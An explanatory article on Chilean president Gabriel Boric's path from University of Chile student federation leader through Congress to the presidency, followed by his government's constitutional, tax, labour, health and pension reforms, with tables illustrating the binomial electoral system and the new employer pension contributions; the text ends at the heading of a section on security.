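# Gabriel Boric: from student leader to president of Chile

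## How did Boric become a student leader?

Gabriel Boric Font (born 11 February 1986) is a Chilean politician who served as president of Chile from 11 March 2022 to 11 March 2026. He took office at 36, younger than any previous president. For the eight years before that, he represented Magallanes, the region at Chile's southern tip where he grew up, in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. Most Chileans first heard of him in December 2011, when he won the presidency of the University of Chile Student Federation (FECh). After he became president of Chile, TIME's *Chile’s Millennial President Is a New Kind of Leftist Leader* described him as having been a "shaggy-haired, radical student leader" in his twenties.

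Student office is unusually important in Chilean politics. Droguett (2024), in *Cultura politica en el movimiento*, points out that parties from the Communists to the hard right drew generations of leaders from the university federations. Boric followed this established route, but he and his contemporaries used it to attack arrangements that older generations had built or come to accept.

### Debt, profit and the dictatorship's laws

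General Augusto Pinochet's military dictatorship ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990. Its 1980 constitution remained in force, with many amendments, after the return to democracy. Changing the basic law on education required a four-sevenths vote in both chambers of Congress. The dictatorship's electoral system, which had two seats per district, gave one to the runner-up coalition unless the winner got twice as many votes. The right could therefore block most deep reforms without winning a majority.

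The pension system dates from the same period. Since 1981 employees have paid 10% of their wages into a personal account, which a private company known as an AFP invests for a fee. The pension depends on what the account holds at retirement, and in 2011 employers added nothing to the savings.

The dictatorship reorganised higher education in 1981 on similar lines. It broke up the regional campuses of the two national universities, let new private universities open and pushed the public ones to finance themselves. Most of the cost moved onto students' fees, as Droguett describes, but enrolment still grew. Chile had 940,164 undergraduates at the end of 2010 (Moyano Barahona and Duharte Solis, 2025, *Dejar de ser una sopa de letras*), and many of them were borrowing.

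Their usual loan was the CAE, which a centre-left government created in 2005. A bank lends the student money for tuition. The university guarantees the debt if the student drops out, and the state guarantees it after graduation. Repayment starts about a year and a half after the student finishes. In 2011 the interest rate was close to 6% above inflation, and the treasury bought part of the loans from the banks at a premium. The banks carried little risk, while graduates began their working lives in debt, often with a degree from an institution that employers did not rate highly.

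The other grievance was that the owners of several private universities got round the law barring universities from making a profit, for example by having the university rent its buildings from companies they also controlled.

Secondary students had already tried to change the system in 2006, occupying schools on a scale unseen in Chile since the dictatorship. President Michelle Bachelet's government set up an advisory council that included students. The right and the Concertación, the centre-left coalition that governed from 1990 to 2010, then agreed in Congress on a new education law that went against what the students had asked for. Droguett traces a lasting distrust of parties and institutions to that episode, and many of the school pupils of 2006 were at university by 2011. That distrust helps explain why, in the election that Boric won, talking to politicians could be held against a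 candidate.

### Punta Arenas and the law school

Boric attended the British School in Punta Arenas, the capital of Magallanes. In 1999 and 2000, barely a teenager, he helped re-establish the city's federation of secondary students. He moved to Santiago in 2004 to study law at the University of Chile.

He did well enough there to work as a teaching assistant in three courses, which the official biography in Columbia University's *Gabriel Boric Font* lists as international human rights law, the institutional history of Chile and theory of justice. The human rights course was taught by José Zalaquett, who had sat on the commission that investigated the dictatorship's killings and disappearances. He later praised Boric's inclination to question and doubt.

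Boric never became a lawyer. After finishing their courses, Chilean law students must pass an oral examination on the core of the degree, write a thesis and complete a work placement before the Supreme Court grants them the title. Boric finished his coursework in 2009, failed the examination in 2011 and did not take it again. He did not write the thesis either, as a critical columnist noted in El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *A un millón de años luz* (2022). The columnist compared him with Patricio Aylwin, who was a law professor long before he became president. Boric has said that he never intended to practise law and wanted to be a writer.

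Boric represented the law faculty on the FECh's council in 2008. The next year he was president of the law students' union and led a 44-day protest against the dean, Roberto Nahum. In 2010 and 2011 he held a student seat in the university senate.

That senate grew out of protests in 1997, when students at state universities mobilised against a government bill on how those universities should run and fund themselves. At the University of Chile, they won a congress of academics, students and staff to write new statutes. This led to a senate in which all three groups make the university's rules. Students elsewhere got nothing comparable and, Droguett reports, accused their colleagues at "la Chile" of abandoning them. The same resentment of Santiago returned in 2011 and had more serious results.

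### The Autonomous Left and the Communist Youth

Boric belonged to the Autonomous Left (Izquierda Autónoma), a group that at this stage existed almost entirely inside universities. It descended from SurDA, a movement of the 1990s that broke up between 2005 and 2008. Former members and younger students then formed local collectives, which united nationally in 2010. Moyano Barahona and Duharte Solis identify the group's intellectual influences as the Italian Marxists Antonio Gramsci and Antonio Negri and the Chilean sociologist Carlos Ruiz, a founder of SurDA. The group believed above all that social movements had to stay independent of the traditional parties, which would otherwise absorb and divide them.

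The Communist Youth, the larger rival, was the student wing of a party with three deputies in Congress. With so few, the Communists could achieve nothing alone, so they needed the Concertación, and by 2011 they had already made electoral deals with it. Francisco Figueroa, an Autonomous Left leader who was then vice-president of the FECh, objected to this. *Fracturas y representación política en el movimiento estudiantil. Chile 2011* (Avendaño, 2014) quotes at length his account, in which the Communists and the Concertación's youth wings would stir up the movement and then channel it into their parties' work in parliament.

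The Autonomous Left and the Communists largely agreed on what was wrong with Chile, and both blamed the market model. Both also accepted elected federations and the need for political parties, although the Autonomous Left objected to Chile's existing parties. A third camp of anarchists and radical collectives, which the press called the "ultra", wanted decisions taken in open assemblies instead. Avendaño places the Autonomous Left between this camp and the Communists. Figueroa also criticised the radicals for justifying violence and for attacking institutions in the abstract.

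Free tuition did not clearly divide the two groups. The Communist Youth had long favoured fees on a sliding scale, with the poorest paying nothing, and at the start of 2011 the Confech, the national confederation of student federations, held the same position. The demand for free university education for everyone emerged during the year, and Moyano Barahona and Duharte Solis describe regional federations organising to push for it without the Santiago leadership.

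### The election of December 2011

The protests began in April over late scholarships and transport passes and an investment company's entry into a private university. By the end of May, students had shut down or occupied sixteen universities. They rejected repeated offers from Sebastián Piñera, the first right-wing president since the dictatorship. On 4 August the government refused to authorise a march, students and police clashed, and by night the protest had spread through Santiago's neighbourhoods. Avendaño calls it the most intense day of protest since 1990 and puts the government's approval at 26%, the lowest for any government since the dictatorship. In October more than a million people voted in an unofficial plebiscite that students and teachers organised, according to CounterVortex's *Chile*.

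The best-known leaders of the movement were Camila Vallejo, the Communist president of the FECh, and Giorgio Jackson, who led the federation at the Catholic University. Boric was a secondary figure. A quarrel in September gave him an opening. It broke out after the Confech called off a march and the two showed they were willing to negotiate with the government. Regional leaders from the radical camp got the Confech to replace Vallejo and Jackson as spokesmen. During a march that month, someone painted a slogan on Santiago's main avenue warning that the Communist Youth was cutting deals.

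Vallejo still stood for re-election to the FECh. Boric ran against her on a list called Creando Izquierda ("Creating the Left") and won with about 30.5% of the vote on 5 and 6 December. AGECVM (2012), a student union in Montreal, included the Santiago Times reports of the result in a press file for its members.

The two candidates disagreed about method. The Cato Institute's *Chile’s Student Protester Generation Plays Constitutional Chaos*, a hostile account, describes Boric as a hardliner who accused Vallejo of negotiating with politicians. The political scientist Robert Funk, writing that week, argued that students could get results only by taking their case into politics but could win student elections only by rejecting politics, so their leaders would not last long (Funk 2011, in *President Boric*). He thought Boric was far more confrontational than Vallejo and closer to students who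 refused all compromise.

The first half of that judgement holds up better than the second. Boric did campaign to Vallejo's left, but his group stood between the Communists and those who refused all compromise. He had also just spent two years in the university senate, a highly institutional role for a student politician. In *Gabriel Boric* (2011), an interview with The Clinic days after the vote, he complained that students should not have to put 200,000 people on the street to get a hearing, so he was presumably willing to talk.

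A win on under a third of the vote was a thin mandate, and the system made it thinner. Several lists split the vote, and the one with the most votes took the presidency without a run-off. Turnout was close to 60%, by the figure in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Elecciones FECh 2026* (2026), so about 18% of the students entitled to vote had chosen Boric. That turnout was high for the FECh, though, and no later election has matched it. Boric also had to share the leadership, since Vallejo stayed on as his vice-president. (They later became allies, and she served in his government.)

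It is hard to say how much of the result was Boric's own doing. In the same round of elections, the Communist Youth lost two other big Santiago federations, at the University of Santiago and the teacher-training university, where Boric was not on the ballot. Avendaño concludes that the Autonomous Left benefited from attacks on the Communists that came mostly from other groups. That seems right, because students were tired of their leadership and Boric was the alternative who did not want to dismantle the whole structure.

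### A year as spokesman, and what the movement won

Boric took over the student movement when it was past its peak. In the week of the election, LatinNews' *Chile* noted that the protests were winding down after more than six months and that Piñera's approval had begun to recover. The government had also got its 2012 budget and a separate education bill through Congress. AS/COA's *Chilean Educational Protests See Change of Guard* expected the new student leaders to be less open to compromise than their predecessors.

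As president of the FECh, Boric was one of the Confech's main spokesmen through 2012. As fewer people protested, he and his group put more effort into argument. SurDA veterans and younger student leaders of the Autonomous Left set up a foundation, Nodo XXI, to work on education policy and train the group's members. One former member told Moyano Barahona and Duharte Solis that running the FECh brought fierce political pressure and required a bigger team to support the president, when the group was in no condition to found a party.

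In May 2012, Boric wrote in *Le Monde Diplomatique* that Chile was still the prisoner of "two rights", an official right wing and a disguised one. He said the disguised one was the Concertación, whose leaders proposed only to manage Pinochet's legacy better. A decade later, he governed with some of the Concertación's parties. His term as student federation president ended in November 2012, and Andrés Fielbaum, another member of the Autonomous Left, succeeded him. The group split four years later.

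The students got one concrete change to the loans during Boric's year. A law of October 2012 cut the interest on the CAE to 2% and let graduates who were up to date with their payments cap them at 10% of their income. The law eased the debt but kept the system of borrowing for a degree, which was what the movement objected to.

The movement made its larger gains through elections. Bachelet, running for a second term in 2013, included its main demands in her programme: free higher education for all within six years and an end to profit throughout the education system. She promised a tax reform to pay for it. Upside Down World's *Chilean student leader Camila Vallejo elected to Congress* credits the 2011 protests with shaping her campaign. Her government passed a law in 2015 ending profit in state-subsidised schools. Free tuition began in 2016 for students from the poorer half of households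 at participating universities, and expanded to the poorest 60% in 2018.

Free tuition has not become universal. The higher education law of 2018 ties each further extension to growth in state revenue, so students from better-off families still pay fees or borrow. Free tuition also did not help people who had already graduated with debts. The CAE was still in place after Bachelet's government and the one that followed, and Boric later tried to abolish it as president.

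## How did he go from Congress to winning the presidency?

Boric stepped down as president of the student federation in November 2012 and ran for the Chamber of Deputies a year later. He stood in Magallanes as an independent, and the voting system made him unlikely to win against the two coalitions that had dominated Congress since 1990.

### Winning under the two-seat system

Chile still used the dictatorship's "binomial" system, which gave each district two seats. Each coalition ran up to two candidates on a joint list, and their votes counted together. An independent counted as a list of one. The top list won both seats only if it got more than twice the votes of the second. Otherwise, each of the two lists won one seat, which went to its candidate with the most votes.

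Suppose that 100,000 people vote in a district:

| List | Votes for each candidate | List total | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition A | 24,000 and 16,000 | 40,000 | 1 |
| Coalition B | 19,000 and 14,000 | 33,000 | 1 |
| Independent | 27,000 | 27,000 | 0 |

The independent gets more votes than any other candidate and still loses, because he is up against the combined vote of each coalition's pair.

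A list was only sure of a seat if it won more than a third of the vote. Boric got 15,418 votes, the most of any candidate in the region, but that was only 26.2%. At least one of the coalitions must therefore have won fewer votes with all its candidates than he won alone. The local news site El Maule Informa calls him the only independent to overcome the electoral system that year. That is probably too strong, since independents seem to have held three seats in that Congress.

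Boric won again in 2017 with 18,626 votes, or 32.8%. The two results are not quite comparable, because Chile had since replaced the binomial system with a proportional one. Magallanes now had three seats, and any list with more than a quarter of the vote was certain to get one. He was still formally an independent, but this time he had the backing of the small Humanist Party, part of his new coalition. El Maule Informa ranks his result second in the country, presumably by share of the vote, since Magallanes has few voters.

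### Eight years as a deputy

In his first term Boric sat on the committees for human rights and indigenous peoples, for labour and social security, and for Chile's remote regions and Antarctic territory. In 2014 he took part in an inquiry into the "Cascadas" case and a related dispute between shareholders of the mining company Soquimich. In his second term he stayed on the remote regions committee and joined the constitution and justice committee, which gave him useful experience for the 2019 negotiations over a new constitution.

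Boric sponsored 122 bills, seven of which became law, according to El Maule Informa. One made street sexual harassment an offence, and another stopped private health insurers from raising prices during the pandemic. Deputies usually sponsor bills in groups, so the count is a poor measure of how much of the work was his.

Boric's most widely noticed bill came a month after he took his seat, when he, Giorgio Jackson and others proposed a constitutional change to let an ordinary law set legislators' pay. Boric said the debate was about inequality and how well Congress represented people, as well as the sums involved. Most of their colleagues were in no hurry, and the change became law only in May 2020, after the mass protests and the start of the pandemic.

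Jackson, Camila Vallejo and Karol Cariola had also come to Congress from the student movement, and with Boric they formed what the press called the "student bench". They were prominent in the debates over President Michelle Bachelet's education reforms. Boric said in The Clinic's *Boric por Reforma* that his group would not support anything that went against the student movement's demands. He and Jackson later opposed a higher education bill, arguing that it would make the state-guaranteed student loan (CAE) permanent, The Clinic reported.

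In 2019 the Chamber's ethics committee fined Boric 5% of his salary for displaying a T-shirt with an image of Jaime Guzmán shot. Guzmán, a right-wing senator and one of the thinkers behind the 1980 constitution, was murdered in 1991.

### From a student group to a national coalition

By 2016 the Autonomous Left disagreed about what Boric, its deputy in Congress, should be doing there. He wanted to work through institutions, talk to Bachelet's centre-left government and build alliances with other parties, while the group's leadership wanted to concentrate on student politics. Carlos Ruiz, the sociologist who had influenced the group from the start, accused Boric and his allies of a "compulsion for rapid rise".

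After the group broke up, Boric and his allies founded the Autonomist Movement to build a broad left-wing coalition like Uruguay's Frente Amplio. They had an early success in October 2016, when Jorge Sharp, a close friend of Boric's, became mayor of Valparaíso, one of Chile's largest cities.

In January 2017, the Autonomist Movement, Jackson's Democratic Revolution and several smaller groups launched the Frente Amplio. Boric helped lead the campaign of its presidential candidate, the journalist Beatriz Sánchez. She came third, but the coalition, less than a year old, won 20 of the 155 seats in the Chamber of Deputies.

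After Sánchez's defeat, Boric reluctantly backed Alejandro Guillier of the centre-left against Sebastián Piñera, who went on to win a second term. According to The Clinic, Boric thought it was not enough to group together everyone who opposed the right.

In 2018 Boric helped found a party, Convergencia Social, through a merger of the Autonomist Movement, the Libertarian Left and other small groups. Ten years earlier, he had been in a student collective that distrusted parties. In *De la impugnación a un nuevo tipo de gestión gubernamental*, a sympathetic account, Rivera-Urrutia (2025) credits him with turning a student protest movement into a force that could build a wide coalition. That description was still generous in 2018, because the Frente Amplio was a collection of small groups that had not yet faced a decision that seriously divided them.

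### The agreement of November 2019

Protests began in Santiago on 18 October 2019 over a rise in public transport fares. They grew into the largest unrest since the dictatorship, with demands about the cost of living, inequality and corruption. Piñera declared a state of emergency and sent soldiers into the streets of the capital, then extended the emergency to other major cities as riots spread.

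Boric was among the loudest critics of this response. He confronted a group of soldiers in Plaza Italia, the square at the centre of the protests. He signed the impeachment of Andrés Chadwick, Piñera's interior minister, and helped present the case to the Senate, which found Chadwick responsible for failing to protect human rights and barred him from public office for five years. Boric also supported a failed attempt to impeach Piñera.

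In the same weeks he was talking to politicians on the right about how to end the crisis. In the early hours of 15 November, leaders of most of the parties in Congress signed an agreement to let voters decide whether Chile should have a new constitution. If they said yes, they would also choose whether to have it written by a body elected entirely for the task or by one in which sitting legislators held half the seats. The Communist Party did not sign, and neither did Convergencia Social, so Boric signed as an individual, the only leader to do so.

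His party temporarily suspended him. Sharp and other members resigned. The Humanist Party, which had backed Boric's re-election two years before, left the Frente Amplio, as did the Greens, the Libertarian Left and others. On 20 December a group found him in a Santiago park, threw beer at him, spat at him, and called him a traitor and a sell-out while he stayed where he was.

*Boric's Government and Its Transformative Hallmark* (Peña and Silva, 2024) describes how his critics on the left saw the agreement as an attempt to end the demonstrations and restore the status quo. In their view, the protests were ordinary people's only leverage over the parties, and Boric had given it away in a deal with those parties. The Autonomous Left had made a similar charge against the Communists in 2011.

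Boric answered that Chile was finally getting rid of a constitution that had stayed rigid for forty years. He was conciliatory towards those who had left the party and said they would keep meeting in the struggle for a fairer country.

Later events partly supported his case for the agreement. In October 2020, 78% of voters backed writing a new constitution, and they chose a fully elected body, the Constitutional Convention, to draft it. The Communists, who had refused to sign the agreement, ran candidates for the Convention. Whether the agreement eased the pressure on the government is harder to judge, because the pandemic took protesters off the streets a few months after it was signed. The agreement did not produce a new constitution, since voters rejected the Convention's draft in 2022.

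Javier Couso, a legal scholar whose argument Peña and Silva summarise, says that Boric staked all his political capital on the agreement. Couso also thinks the choice was less of a break with the left than it looked, because the Chilean left has usually preferred to pursue even radical aims through the law. Boric was willing to risk more for this approach in 2019 than before, but it fits his record. By then he had spent two years in the university senate and nearly six in Congress, and he had left one group because it would not work through institutions.

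### The pension withdrawals

Congress let Chileans withdraw money early from their compulsory pension accounts three times in 2020 and 2021, to give households cash during the pandemic, when many people could not work. Boric supported the withdrawals but said in 2026 that he regretted doing so. He gave his last speech as a deputy in early December 2021, in the debate on a fourth withdrawal, which failed.

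One objection was that early withdrawals would reduce people's pensions. Money taken out stops earning returns, so the loss grows with time. If savings earn 4% a year above inflation, withdrawing a million pesos at 35 means having about 3.2 million fewer at 65. People with small balances could empty their accounts altogether.

The other objection was inflation. In March 2022, the month Boric took office, annual inflation was close to 8%, and the Central Bank expected it to reach about 10% by midyear. In a report cited by Rivera-Urrutia, the bank attributed inflation mainly to the surge in spending during 2021, which it linked to the withdrawals and a steep rise in government spending. Disrupted supply chains and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made inflation worse.

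The UDI (2026), a right-wing opposition party, later argued that Boric could not take credit for bringing inflation down because he and several of his ministers had promoted the withdrawals. The party has a point about his responsibility, but it leaves out that Piñera's government, in which the UDI took part, was in charge of public spending in 2021.

### The candidate of last resort

The campaign for a new constitution brought the Frente Amplio and the Communists closer. Boric pushed for the opposition to run fewer lists in the May 2021 elections to avoid splitting its vote. The Frente Amplio and the Communist-led bloc formed a joint list, Apruebo Dignidad, which became the second-largest group in the Constitutional Convention.

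Boric's support for unity did not extend to the centre-left. He defended the Frente Amplio's refusal to hold primaries with the parties of Bachelet's former coalition. The Clinic reported him saying that primaries should rest on shared ideas and were otherwise just "power for power's sake". Around this time, two deputies, Pablo Vidal and Natalia Castillo, resigned from the Frente Amplio. Boric played down the loss by noting how few votes they had won.

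Boric was not the obvious candidate for president. Polls favoured Daniel Jadue, the Communist mayor of Recoleta, a district of Santiago. The Frente Amplio wanted Sánchez to run again, but she preferred to stand for the Convention. Other possible candidates were little known or under 35, the minimum age for a president. Boric had turned 35 in February 2021, and Convergencia Social nominated him the next month.

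The party also did not have enough registered members to put forward a presidential candidate. Its supporters organised a hurried signature drive and reached the required number one day before the deadline.

Boric won the primary on 18 July 2021, beating Jadue by 60.4% to 39.6%. His total of more than a million votes was higher than that of any candidate in the right's primary on the same day. It was the second time he had beaten a better-known Communist, but in 2011 he had been the candidate less willing to negotiate, and since then he had signed the agreement that the Communists rejected.

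### Two rounds against Kast

The first round, on 21 November, had seven candidates. Boric and Sebastián Sichel, the candidate of the mainstream right, led early polls. Sichel then lost ground to José Antonio Kast, a former deputy who had founded the Republican Party to the right of the traditional parties. Kast campaigned on law and order and conservative Christian values, and opposed the work of the Convention. Boric promised higher taxes on the rich, a stronger welfare state, action on climate change and an end to the private pension system. He also said he wanted to end neoliberalism, the market model that the dictatorship had introduced in Chile.

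Kast came first with 1,961,779 votes (27.91%) and Boric second with 1,815,024 (25.82%), according to the *Memoria Institucional Año 2021* (2023), the annual report of Chile's highest electoral court, the Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones. The candidates of the old centre-right and centre-left coalitions finished fourth and fifth. Nearly half of the voters had chosen neither finalist, so both men had to look for support outside their own camps.

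Sichel and Franco Parisi, a populist economist who had come third, endorsed Kast. Boric needed the centre-left voters whose parties he had spent a decade criticising, and he toned down his message to win them over. Yasna Provoste, the centre-left's defeated candidate, endorsed him, as did former presidents Ricardo Lagos and Bachelet. Bachelet, then the UN human rights chief, came back to Chile to announce her support.

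Boric won on 19 December with 55.87% of the vote, according to the near-complete count reported in La Voz's *Quién es Gabriel Boric, el líder millennial de izquierda*. He received more than 4.6 million votes, more than any previous Chilean presidential candidate. Turnout was about 56%, and according to MercoPress (2021), this was the first presidential election since voting became voluntary in 2012 in which more than half of registered Chileans voted.

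Patricio Silva, in the book he edited with Carlos Peña, argues that the moderate left's support won Boric the election. He finds this ironic because, in his view, Boric had built his career on contempt for that group. Endorsements do not prove that voters followed them, but the vote totals support Silva's argument. Boric gained about 2.8 million votes between the rounds, while the total number of votes rose by little more than 1.1 million. Unless a great many first-round voters stayed home for the runoff, he must have won over well over a million people who had first voted for someone else.

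Boric probably won few votes from the traditional right. Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser, another contributor to the book, finds that right-wing voters decisively backed Kast to keep Boric out, even though their own parties had differences with Kast. The higher turnout must also have helped one side, but the totals alone cannot show how the new voters split.

Boric was able to reach the run-off with barely a quarter of the first-round vote in November because many voters had turned away from the parties that had run Chile since 1990. He won in December because a large part of the old centre-left's electorate came over to him. Peña and Silva, who are sceptical of his programme, think he changed his tone more than his aims and still wanted to replace the development model Chile had followed since 1990.

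In the November 2021 elections, Boric's coalition, Apruebo Dignidad, won 37 of the 155 seats in the Chamber. It held only five of the 50 in the Senate. Even with the support of the centre-left parties, Boric had no secure majority in either chamber. On 2 March 2022, nine days before his inauguration, he made a farewell visit to the Chamber and told its staff that nothing done there would be possible without them, according to the Cámara de Diputadas y Diputados de Chile's *Cuenta Pública 2021-2022* (2022).

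## What did his government try to change, and what became law?

Boric had promised higher taxes, the end of the private pension companies (AFPs), a universal health fund and the cancellation of student debt. Democratic Socialism, a group of centre-left parties that included the Socialists, joined his government, but he still needed votes from the opposition, small parties or independents to pass any law.

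Boric's government was also short of money. It had been elected to spend more, but it had to start by cutting spending. Pandemic aid had pushed the state's deficit above 7% of GDP in 2021, and inflation was still climbing toward its peak of 14.1% in August 2022.

Boric accepted this from the start. He appointed Mario Marcel, the president of the Central Bank, as finance minister, which reassured businesses alarmed by the protests and the Constitutional Convention. Public spending fell by 23% after inflation in 2022, mainly because mass subsidies ended, and the government ran its first budget surplus since 2012. Deficits returned the next year, but inflation was down to 3.9% by December 2023. Rivera-Urrutia credits the budget cuts with helping to lower it. The Central Bank's interest rate increases, to 11.25%, must also have contributed a lot.

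The political side of the first cabinet was weaker. Giorgio Jackson handled relations with Congress, where many members did not think they could deal with him. Izkia Siches, a doctor prominent in Boric's run-off campaign, became interior minister without experience in security, the ministry's most difficult responsibility. Jackson described the governing parties as concentric circles, with Apruebo Dignidad in the middle and Democratic Socialism further out. The description was awkward because the government needed Democratic Socialism's votes.

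### Two rejected constitutions

When Boric took office, the Convention was four months from finishing its draft constitution, and his programme depended heavily on that draft. The existing constitution gave private providers a large role in health, education and pensions, and it required special majorities for many important laws. A new one could require the state to provide these services and make those laws easier to pass. But the sitting Congress would still have had to vote for them, so the government was probably expecting too much from the draft even if voters approved it.

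The draft described Chile as a social and democratic state and guaranteed many social rights. It called the country "plurinational" and gave Indigenous peoples autonomous territories and their own justice systems. It also required equal representation of women in public bodies and replaced the Senate with a weaker chamber for the regions. The Constitutional Court would have lost its power to review bills before they became law. A new council would have appointed judges. Congress would have had only a minority on the council, and the government would have had no influence over it.

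On 4 September 2022, voters rejected the draft constitution by 62% to 38%. Plurinationality was among the most disputed parts. By late 2022, 85% of Chileans supported recognising Indigenous peoples, but within a single nation, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report Chile* (2026), a German foundation's assessment of the country's democracy and economy. Rivera-Urrutia puts more blame on the Convention, where almost two-thirds of the members were independents and no agreement between parties set limits in advance. The government had strongly backed the draft, so some people presumably voted against Boric as well.

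Two days later he changed his cabinet. Carolina Tohá replaced Siches at the interior ministry and Ana Lya Uriarte took over relations with Congress from Jackson. Both came from the old Concertación, the coalition Boric had once called a disguised right wing. *After Boric* (2025), an analysis published by Phenomenal World, treats the resulting shift towards Democratic Socialism as the beginning of the left's defeat inside the government. Rivera-Urrutia thinks Boric made the change mainly to get a working security policy and better political management. Boric needed both, and he probably could not have passed much by moving further from the centre.

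Congress agreed on a second attempt at a new constitution, with tighter rules. Experts chosen by Congress wrote a first text, and an elected council then revised it. José Antonio Kast's Republicans won the most seats on that council in May 2023, and right-wing parties together controlled the final text. It declared Chile "one and indivisible". Voters rejected this draft too, by 56% to 44%, in December 2023. Most of the left had campaigned against it, even though rejecting it would keep the constitution they had wanted to replace for years.

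Boric did not seek a third attempt at a new constitution. Congress had meanwhile made the old one easier to amend, as Bertelsmann Stiftung notes. Amendments now need four-sevenths of each chamber instead of three-fifths or two-thirds. In January 2023 Congress also abolished the four-sevenths requirement for a class of ordinary but important laws, including the basic law on education. That requirement had been one of the obstacles the students faced in 2011.

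### Raising less tax than planned

Boric's campaign programme aimed to eventually raise tax revenue by 8% to 8.5% of GDP. Finance Minister Mario Marcel's tax bill was already much smaller, at 3.6%. In March 2023, the Chamber of Deputies voted not to consider it, so deputies never voted on the details. Rivera-Urrutia attributes the defeat largely to a group of deputies from small parties who withheld their support.

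Marcel then invited every party in Congress to negotiate a wider pact on growth, social spending and public finances. Only the Republicans stayed away. The talks led to a 2024 law against tax evasion, which aims to raise 1.5% of GDP without increasing tax rates. They also opened the way for quicker investment permits, which business wanted. A state commission had found that the more complex permits took 17 months on average. In July 2025, Congress passed a law meant to cut processing times by 30% to 70%, partly by replacing low-risk permits with sworn declarations.

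The main new tax was the mining royalty, which Congress passed in 2023 after more than four years of debate that began before Boric took office. Large copper producers pay 1% of their sales plus a share of their operating profits that rises with the profit margin. The royalty raised more than US$1.55 billion for regions and municipalities in its first year, according to Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Gobierno del Presidente Boric alcanza la mayor producción legislativa* (2026), the government's own account of its laws.

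### Shorter hours, higher wages and free hospital care

The bill for a 40-hour week also predated Boric's presidency. Camila Vallejo and Karol Cariola, his colleagues from the student movement, proposed it in Congress in 2017. It passed in 2023 and cuts the legal working week in stages, from 45 hours to 44 in 2024, 42 in 2026 and 40 in 2028. Phasing in the cut gave employers time to adjust and helped the bill win votes outside the governing parties.

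The monthly minimum wage rose 54%, from 350,000 pesos when Boric took office to 539,000 in January 2026. Prices rose by roughly a quarter in the same period, so the wage's buying power grew by a little over a fifth.

Critics say these measures reduced employment. In Cooperativa's *Oposición valora giro de Kast en materia de empleo* (2026), the Republican deputy Agustín Romero blames the shorter working week and the higher minimum wage for Chile's unemployment. Labour costs rose 3.8% in the year to April 2025. But Rivera-Urrutia considers it unreasonable to blame labour costs alone, because interest rates were high throughout the period and investment was weak. The two laws may have contributed to weak hiring without being its main cause.

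In September 2022, the government abolished the remaining charges for treatment in public hospitals and clinics. The poorest patients already paid nothing, and the change extended free care to everyone in the public insurance scheme, which covers nearly 80% of the population. The government lacked the majority it needed for a larger health reform, but it could make this change without one.

Patients still faced long waits for free care. More than 2.1 million people were waiting for a first appointment with a specialist and 365,118 for an operation, according to the latest official count available when Canales and Gálvez (2026) wrote *Minsal y Mineduc, los ministerios de las reformas pendientes del gobierno*. Boric had promised to cut the median wait to 200 days, but the ministry admitted in 2025 that it would not meet that target before he left office.

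### The pension reform

The 2025 pension reform was the largest change his government made to the system the dictatorship left. Until then, employers had paid only for disability and death insurance, which cost about 1.5% of wages. Michelle Bachelet and Sebastián Piñera had both tried and failed to reform this arrangement.

Boric's pension bill of November 2022 would have closed the AFPs, the private companies that manage workers' retirement savings. A public body would have run the accounts, separate managers would have invested the savings, and a new employer contribution of 6% would have gone into social insurance. The right wanted the new contribution to go into workers' own accounts. The Chamber passed a version in January 2024, but the government then needed opposition votes in the Senate, and it took another year to reach a deal.

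That deal kept the AFPs and split employers' contributions between individual accounts and social insurance. Rivera-Urrutia describes keeping the AFPs as the concession needed to reach the agreement. The Chamber gave final approval on 29 January 2025 by 110 votes to 38 (Ministerio de Hacienda, *Congreso despachó a ley la reforma previsional*, 2025).

Under the schedule in the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Seguridad económica, pública y social*, the employer's contribution started at 1% of pay in August 2025 and rose to 3.5% a year later. It goes to 4.3% in August 2027 and then rises by about 0.7 points each August until it reaches 8.5% in 2033. The 3.5% includes the old insurance premium of about 1.5%, so the step from 1% was smaller than it looks, and the full increase for employers is seven points, not 8.5.

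On a monthly wage of one million pesos, the employer's money goes to:

| Purpose | Since August 2026 (3.5%) | From August 2033 (8.5%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The worker's own AFP account | 1,000 | 45,000 |
| Contribution with a protected return | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| Disability and death insurance, and compensation for women | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Total, in pesos | 35,000 | 85,000 |

The worker still saves 100,000 pesos on top of this.

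The contribution with a protected return works much like a loan from workers. It helps pay for higher pensions now, while a public fund records the amount in each worker's name and repays it with interest at retirement, backed by a state guarantee. This was a compromise between the left, which wanted money from today's payrolls to go to current pensioners, and the right, which wanted workers to keep a claim to that money. The arrangement is temporary, and this part of the contribution is eventually supposed to go into individual accounts as well.

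Pensioners who qualify receive 0.1 UF a month for each year they contributed, up to 25 years, so the maximum is 2.5 UF, or about 100,000 pesos. The UF is a unit of account that follows inflation. Men need at least 20 years of contributions to qualify and women need 10, although the threshold for women will later rise to 15.

Because women live longer on average, they get smaller monthly pensions, and they now also receive compensation for the difference. A woman who retires at 65 gets the same pension as a man of that age with the same savings and family. At 60, the legal retirement age for women, she gets only 5% of the compensation, which gives her a strong incentive to keep working.

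The law also raises the state's basic pension, which most older people receive, to 250,000 pesos. People aged 82 or over got the increase in September 2025. Those over 75 are due to get it in 2026, and those over 65 in 2027.

The AFPs avoided abolition and will eventually receive 14.5% of a worker's pay to invest, up from 10%. In return, they will face more competition on fees. Every two years, the state will pick 10% of members at random and offer them to the company with the lowest fee, which must keep that fee for five years. Members can refuse the move. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Presidente Boric y ministros Jara y Marcel firman el decreto* (2025) sets the first auction for August 2027. Marcel conceded that the higher contribution would discourage some hiring, but he expected investment financed by the extra savings to create enough jobs to offset most of the loss.

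The contribution schedule has not changed so far. *Reforma de pensiones* (La Prensa Austral, 2026) reported in August that employers had begun paying 3.5% on time under Kast, who succeeded Boric in March 2026. The law allows a two-year delay if the measures against tax evasion raise less than expected.

Other parts of the pension reform look less secure. *El dilema del gobierno en la reforma de pensiones* (Marusic, 2026) reports that Kast's government has considered postponing or redesigning the auctions, but had not decided by July and would need Congress to agree. His finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, argued that the treasury did not have to pay into the new public fund until 2028, but the pensions regulator and the comptroller general disagreed. In November, Quiroz committed the money under threat of impeachment (Cooperativa, *Amenazado con una AC, Quiroz retrocedió en controversia presupuestaria*,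 2026).

### The turn on security

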